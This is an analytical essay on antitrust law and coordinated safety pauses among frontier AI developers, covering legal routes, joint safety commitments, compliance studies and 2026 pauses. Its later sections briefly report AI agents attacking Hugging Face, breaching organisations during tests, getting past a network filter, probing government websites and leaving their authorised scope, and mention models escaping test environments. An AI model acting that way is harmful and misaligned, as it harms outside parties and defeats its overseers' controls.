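### Why a safety defence may fail

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethical rule that stopped its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

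The decision is a problem for developers even if they escape the per se rule. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs effects on competition, and the engineers argued that competition itself was dangerous. Developers that agree to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably stops the agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

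Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The difference is mainly one of scale, and developers would have to persuade a judge that the scale justifies a different rule.

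Developers would find it easier to defend an agreement to use the same safety test than an agreement to delay releases. A shared test lets customers compare the safety of models and make a better-informed choice between them, which benefits competition.

### The terms that make a promise enforceable

Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) assesses the antitrust risk of the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett described. Voluntary pausing carries little risk because section 1 requires an agreement, and a company that decides alone has not made one. A formal pausing agreement carries the most risk because its signatories promise one another to curtail research and supply.

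A shared auditor is an intermediate case, because each developer signs only with the auditor, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor with objective tests would give developers a reasonable but uncertain argument that the rule of reason should apply. If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it have not conspired.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing by its own decision, but to assist a rival it would presumably need the rival's consent. Felstead argues that the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to limit output.

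Felstead mainly argues that the terms that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists. He lists commitment, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection, all of which developers in a prisoner's dilemma need. A prosecutor or plaintiff could use them to show who agreed, what they agreed to, and how they meant to punish anyone who went on competing.

A developer that signs an agreement that breaks antitrust law remains liable even if it later breaks its promise, because the agreement itself is the offence. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a developer that cheated could cite antitrust law to avoid paying the agreed penalty. The legal risk therefore discourages careful companies from signing and may make the agreement harder to enforce against those that do.

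Developers have more legal room without a contract. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, each firm holds back because it can see its rival doing the same and expects a race if it speeds up. US courts do not treat such mutual awareness as an agreement under section 1. But the firms need to see each other's progress, and an arrangement to exchange private information about it could itself bring them under section 1.

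### A lawsuit over public statements

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They claim that on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and his rivals endorsed it, the companies agreed to slow down, and that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable.

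*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to the companies deciding to do so together. Their case is difficult because the executives endorsed a direction in public but made firm promises only about evaluators and set no common limit. A signed agreement on safety tiers would give later plaintiffs the evidence that this complaint seems to lack.

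### Four legal routes

Developers that want a binding agreement have four main ways to reduce the risk.

| Route | What it could protect | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **National Cooperative Research and Production Act** | Joint research and testing | In force, but a proposed exception for safety pauses is not |
| **Agency guidance** | Conduct that the agencies describe, and only against action by the agencies | Inquiry opened in February; Justice Department reportedly considering guidance in October |
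| **Statutory exemption** | Conduct named in the statute | Proposal on sharing threat information reportedly added to the defence bill by September |
| **Legal duty** | Conduct that the law requires | Federal proposals not yet law in late November |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research and to the work of standards bodies. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Designing attack tests together or exchanging technical benchmarks would probably qualify.

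The Act does not protect agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, so an agreement on tiers would be only partly protected. Developers could build a common cyber test under the Act, but it would not cover a promise to keep any model that passes the test off the market. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes an amendment that would allow such limits if they responded to a specific danger and were transparent, temporary and open to review.

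### Guidance from the agencies

Until December 2024, companies could consult joint guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for some collaborations, such as groups with no more than 20 percent of a market, or joint research with at least three independent rivals. An agreement that included most frontier developers would have met neither test, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would judge collaborations outside the safety zones.

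The agencies withdrew the guidelines at the end of the Biden administration and opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026. Aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that comments closed in May and that the agencies had issued nothing new by July. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance in October. In mid-November, most of the experts whom the Chamber consulted still wanted guidance, and almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption.

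In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signatures of an attack, without breaking antitrust law. According to an article on Mondaq, this statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

A developer can also ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific plan. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to say. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, has promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. But a favourable reply reflects only the department's present intention, so a later administration, a state attorney general or a group of subscribers could still sue.

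### An exemption written by Congress

A statute could protect developers from all of these plaintiffs. Congress did this for cybersecurity in 2015, when it allowed companies to exchange information about threats without breaking antitrust law.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a similar exemption for AI, covering information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported the effort, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that the text had gone into the annual defence bill. An exemption on those terms would let developers warn each other that a model was dangerous, but would not let them agree to withhold it.

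AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). In his essay, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might serve the same purpose. It already lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence, and it gives companies that carry them out an antitrust defence. Felstead mentions it as a subject for further work. Using it would require a president who wants such an agreement, but Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

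### Replacing the agreement with a law

Felstead considers a legal duty the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Congress would require every frontier developer to stop at stated capability thresholds, so the companies would not need an agreement among themselves. They could still campaign for the law together, because US antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying.

The bill closest to this, the FRONTIER Act, went to a House committee in July. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach a vote in December. The federal proposals for mandatory rules had still not become law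 in late November, according to Tam in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

Laws of this kind replace an agreement only on the terms that the laws themselves set. California law lets each developer choose the release threshold in the safety framework it publishes, so developers that privately agreed to use the same threshold could not defend that agreement by pointing to the law.

### The European Union

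Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to slow AI development fits that wording more closely than it fits anything in the Sherman Act.

The same article allows an exception for agreements that promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Companies that rely on it must prove they meet all four conditions. Regulation 2023/1066 applies the exception to some joint research, on the reasoning that companies with complementary skills can bring consumers new or better products sooner. Developers that agreed to bring products to market later would struggle to use the exception.

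Keeping an arrangement informal may also protect developers less in Europe. Enforcers there can act against concerted practices or exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains in a discussion of pricing software.

### Does safety coordination protect incumbents?

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, supports guidelines but is suspicious of an antitrust exemption. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver.

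Large developers have a motive to support a minimum safety standard that bars open release, because it would remove some of their cheapest competition. A September report by Mozilla put the leading closed American models only a little over four months ahead of open-weight competitors, which customers can often run more cheaply. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute said he thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere, but that the companies are also commercially vulnerable.

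An outside evaluator may not be neutral. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years for its evaluation work. A company that helps write a threshold, or pays the firm that applies it, could influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

The objection that these agreements favour incumbents fits some rules much better than others. Requiring every signatory to spend $20 million a year on audits would favour incumbents, because the audits would cost 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $200 million. A limit on how fast the most capable models may improve has nearly the opposite effect, because it restrains the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up. Signatories could answer much of the criticism by scaling costs to company size, admitting any developer on equal terms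 and letting an independent body set the thresholds.

Other critics argue that developers don't need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. OpenAI takes a similar view of its talks with Anthropic and Google. Altman wrote the work doesn't have to wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

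These statements are probably right about shared tests, incident reports and threat information. They are much less reassuring about an agreement to delay models, because the per se rule may apply. Felstead argues that a company's lawyers may advise against even the legally safer kinds of cooperation, because a case could take years and the agencies cannot promise that nobody else will sue.

### Do more competitors make the race worse?

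Antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition usually benefits the public. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, an unreviewed preprint, claims that competition in AI can harm the public instead. In the main model, two firms improve their systems over time, and the first to release wins a larger share of the market. Each fears that the other will release first, so both release too early. Qi argues that every additional competitor makes this problem worse and calls this a "concentration paradox".

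Suppose quality is 1 − e^(−t) after t years, firms discount profits at 10 percent a year, and the first to release gets 60 percent of the market. Under the paper's formulas, a monopolist would wait 2.4 years and release a model at 91 percent of the highest possible quality. With two firms, release would come after about 8.6 months, at 51 percent.

The result assumes that a better model does less harm and a perfect one does none. That is reasonable when the harm comes from bad medical advice. But capability thresholds exist because a more capable model can be more dangerous if misused, and waiting for a better one would not by itself make the release any safer. The effect of extra competitors also varies between models of competition. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams sometimes lowers the risk.

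In Qi's model, a well-chosen minimum standard for release leads both firms to release on the socially best date without removing either one. So even if Qi is right, it does not follow that regulators should want fewer AI companies.

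## What developers have signed and whether they kept it

Frontier developers have signed several joint texts on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption. The legal risk was probably small, because none of these texts sets a shared capability threshold or makes one company's releases depend on another's.

### Five texts compared

| Text | Signatories | Common tiers | Who checks | What follows a breach |
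|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House commitments (2023)** | 15 companies in two groups; Apple joined later | None | No common body | Bad publicity |
| **Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024)** | 16 companies, later 20 | None; each company sets its own thresholds | No common body | Bad publicity |
| **EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025)** | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others; xAI signed only the safety chapter | None; each company defines its own measurable tiers | The European Commission's AI Office | Possible fines if the company has also broken the AI Act |
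| **White House Accord (29 September 2026)** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | None | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, all chosen by the company | Nothing in law |
| **Paris Call (9 November 2026)** | Ten companies and six countries | None; signatories promise a common framework for evaluation | Independent experts, with the developer's help | No sanctions |

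OpenAI and Anthropic have signed all five texts. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the Seoul commitments and the Accord, which no outside body can enforce. Meta refused to sign the European code, the only one of the five backed by fines. Barrett's work on treaties would predict roughly this pattern, since an agreement attracts more members when it requires less of them, but five texts are too few to prove anything.

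The 2023 promises covered general good practice. Companies said they would test models internally and externally before release, guard against cyberattacks and insider threats, label AI-generated content and share information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The administration described these promises as steps to take while it worked on regulation.

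The Seoul commitments came closer to an agreement on tiers. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Governments agreed to identify shared thresholds for severe risk, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit of February 2025. Transformer's *Leaked* found no thresholds in a draft of that summit's statement, and no plan for developing any. The final statement did not add them.

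The European code requires each signatory to define at least one risk tier that its model has not yet reached, according to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An agreement among developers could copy this rule, which requires a developer to define its next tier before it has a finished model it wants to sell. A developer could still set that tier so high that it never applies, but a common threshold would prevent this.

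### The White House Accord

The Accord fits on one page. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promises four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways.
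2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The first layer covers training as well as release, so it applies to internal prototypes like the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face. However, the Accord doesn't specify any capability that would require a company to stop training or withhold a model. The board committee has to ensure that the company fixes problems, but each company decides what counts as a problem.

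Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. Two signatories with equally dangerous models could therefore receive different verdicts from their auditors. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could still write a common test.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text leaves open turning the four layers into law later. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

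On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
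| **31 January 2027** | Aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

None of these dates had arrived when the White House announced them, so the Accord has no record of compliance yet. The dates make parts of it checkable, such as whether a company has an external auditor on 31 December. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators, so they probably have less to do to meet the first date than signatories with no such arrangement. The word "aim" weakens the third promise, because a company whose committee meets in March could say that it had aimed for January.

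The "minimum internal standards" are also ambiguous. If all six companies adopt the same minimum, they will have a common floor for controls, though still not for capabilities. If each writes its own, the result will resemble the Seoul frameworks.

The task force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its deadline is 1 February, one day after the companies' last deadline, so the report could in principle include a first account of whether they complied.

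### The Paris Call

The Paris Call goes further on shared measurement. Governments, developers and researchers promised to build a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). If this works, developers could compare models before agreeing on a threshold, which is difficult under their present frameworks.

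Developers also promised to disclose their models' known capabilities, limitations and risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight, and set up ways to shut models down. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

A shutdown mechanism does little without a rule on when to use it. The declaration sets no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), and it creates no international authority that could order a halt. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* adds that the declaration does not specify how to stop a system running on many servers. That problem is even harder for signatories that publish the weights of some models, such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs.

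Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Japan and the United Kingdom are not among the six signatories either, though their representatives and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

### What studies of compliance found

Enough time has passed to check whether companies kept the promises they made in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used only public disclosures to score 16 companies on a rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent.

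The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent. A company could have excellent security and still score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. But its competitors in an agreement could not rely on security they had not been allowed to check.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments had published a frontier safety policy, according to METR's comparison of company policies. The table shows how many of the twelve policies contained the parts most relevant to an agreement on tiers.

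| Part of the policy | Number of companies | Share of the 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| **Any published policy** | 12 | 60% |
| **Capability thresholds** | 9 | 45% |
| **Conditions for halting deployment** | 9 | 45% |
| **Conditions for halting development** | 8 | 40% |
| **All three of these parts** | 6 | 30% |

The six companies in the last row are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Because they include several of the leaders, the policies covered more of frontier development than the count suggests. The count also makes the policies look firmer than they are, since METR recorded only whether a passage existed, and Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause.

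*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the quality of the same twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices already present among the twelve would have scored 52 percent.

One assessment found that companies generally failed to specify capability thresholds for pausing development, while METR found conditions for halting development in eight policies. Both findings can be right, because METR counts a policy if it includes a statement that the company will stop when it cannot manage the risk, even if the statement doesn't specify which test result would make the company stop.

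Both studies mostly measure what companies have written, which is the easiest part of compliance to observe. They don't show whether the companies followed their policies, since a developer can ignore an excellent policy or be careful despite a poor one.

### Late reports and promises too vague to break

Three cases from 2025 are easier to judge because they involve dates and documents.

**xAI** published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would release a revised version within three months. It broke that promise by missing the May deadline, and it offered no public explanation at the time. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out the missed deadline. xAI released the final framework in August.

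**Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of violating the Seoul commitments. Google told Time that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

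The accusation is reasonable, since a safety report is most useful before people start using a model. Companies promised in 2023 to report on each significant new model, and in Seoul to be transparent, but neither text sets a deadline. Google fell short of what the promises were presumably for, though it is harder to show that it broke their wording.

**OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the report in which it normally describes a model's safety tests. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. The 2023 commitments apply to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, and they list GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. GPT-4.1 was stronger than GPT-4 but was not the strongest model on the market at release. OpenAI probably complied if "current" refers to the time of a model's release, but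 not if it refers to 2023.

Signatories could have avoided the last two disputes by writing more specific commitments. For example, a rule could forbid a developer to give anyone outside the company access to a model until its safety report was public, even if the developer called the release experimental. The rule could apply to every model that scored above a fixed level on a named test. Establishing a breach would then require only the model's test score, the date outsiders first got access, and the date the report was published.

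The most important promises in the newer texts would still be hard to break in this clear sense. If a model escapes a test environment, its developer can say that the controls were "robust" but that it did not foresee that method of escape. An auditor who finds twenty faults cannot conclude that the company has violated the Accord, because the Accord may only require the company to fix them. The December dates are more precise, but they cover setting up teams and committees.

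Vague promises can still be useful. The studies and the parliamentarians' letter were possible because companies had promised something in public, and such criticism may have led companies to publish some reports sooner. Signatories to an agreement with deposits or fines, though, would need to agree on what counts as a breach before anyone lost money.

### Companies that held back alone in 2026

The strongest restraint of 2026 came from companies acting on their own.

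| Time in 2026 | What the company stopped | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| **August, OpenAI** | Two weeks of deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| **August, Anthropic** | External cyber evaluations, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests |
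| **September, OpenAI** | Other training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | An agent in training had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot |
| **September, OpenAI** | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests |

Axios reported OpenAI's two-week pause, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the date on which the company's largest run resumed. Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

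Accounts differ on what led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced it to the agent that got past the filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

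These measures went further than anything the five texts required. The Accord did not exist until 29 September, and it would not oblige OpenAI to stop a training run. The shelved release is the closest to what an agreement on tiers would require, because OpenAI withheld a model in response to a test result. But OpenAI chose the test, judged the result and can decide alone when to release the model.

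### Can a developer slow down by itself?

Two leading companies stopped valuable work while competitors remained free to continue, and neither collapsed, so a developer can sometimes slow down alone. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and the president's opposition are obstacles to a coordinated effort. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

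A short pause gives up much less of a developer's lead than the slowdown Amodei has asked for. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, stopping for two weeks uses up about 15 percent of its lead. Six weeks, the length of Anthropic's pretraining delay, would use up 46 percent, and an extra year is four times the whole lead. So the August pauses don't show whether a company would hold back for as long as alignment research might need.

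The pauses also followed incidents or failed tests, which change a company's incentives. In the earlier example where each breach adds its own danger, X is the loss a developer expects from the danger its own breach adds. When X is above 3, the developer holds back even if no one else does. If an incident raises its estimate of X from 2 to 4, it will stop without any agreement, and it will start again once new safeguards bring X below 3.

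This would explain why the August pauses were short and ended after the company had changed its safeguards. After an attack on another business, continuing also risks lawsuits, lost customers and a second attack, so a company that stops may be protecting itself. An agreement on tiers is meant to restrain a developer that has had no such incident and still puts X at 2, although the danger to everyone else may be much greater.

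OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents in or before July and both restricted their work that summer, so in August each probably lost less ground to the other than it would have in an ordinary month. The timing was less favourable to OpenAI in September, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, two days after OpenAI's agent got past the filter.

Some failed tests may also not have led to a pause. Companies have much more reason to announce that they stopped a training run for safety than that a model failed a test and they carried on. Without a record of both, nobody can calculate how often bad results lead to a pause.

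Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview in April because of what the model could do is better evidence that a developer can act before an accident. But about two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had a similar early test score. Anthropic could not keep comparable capabilities off the market by itself.
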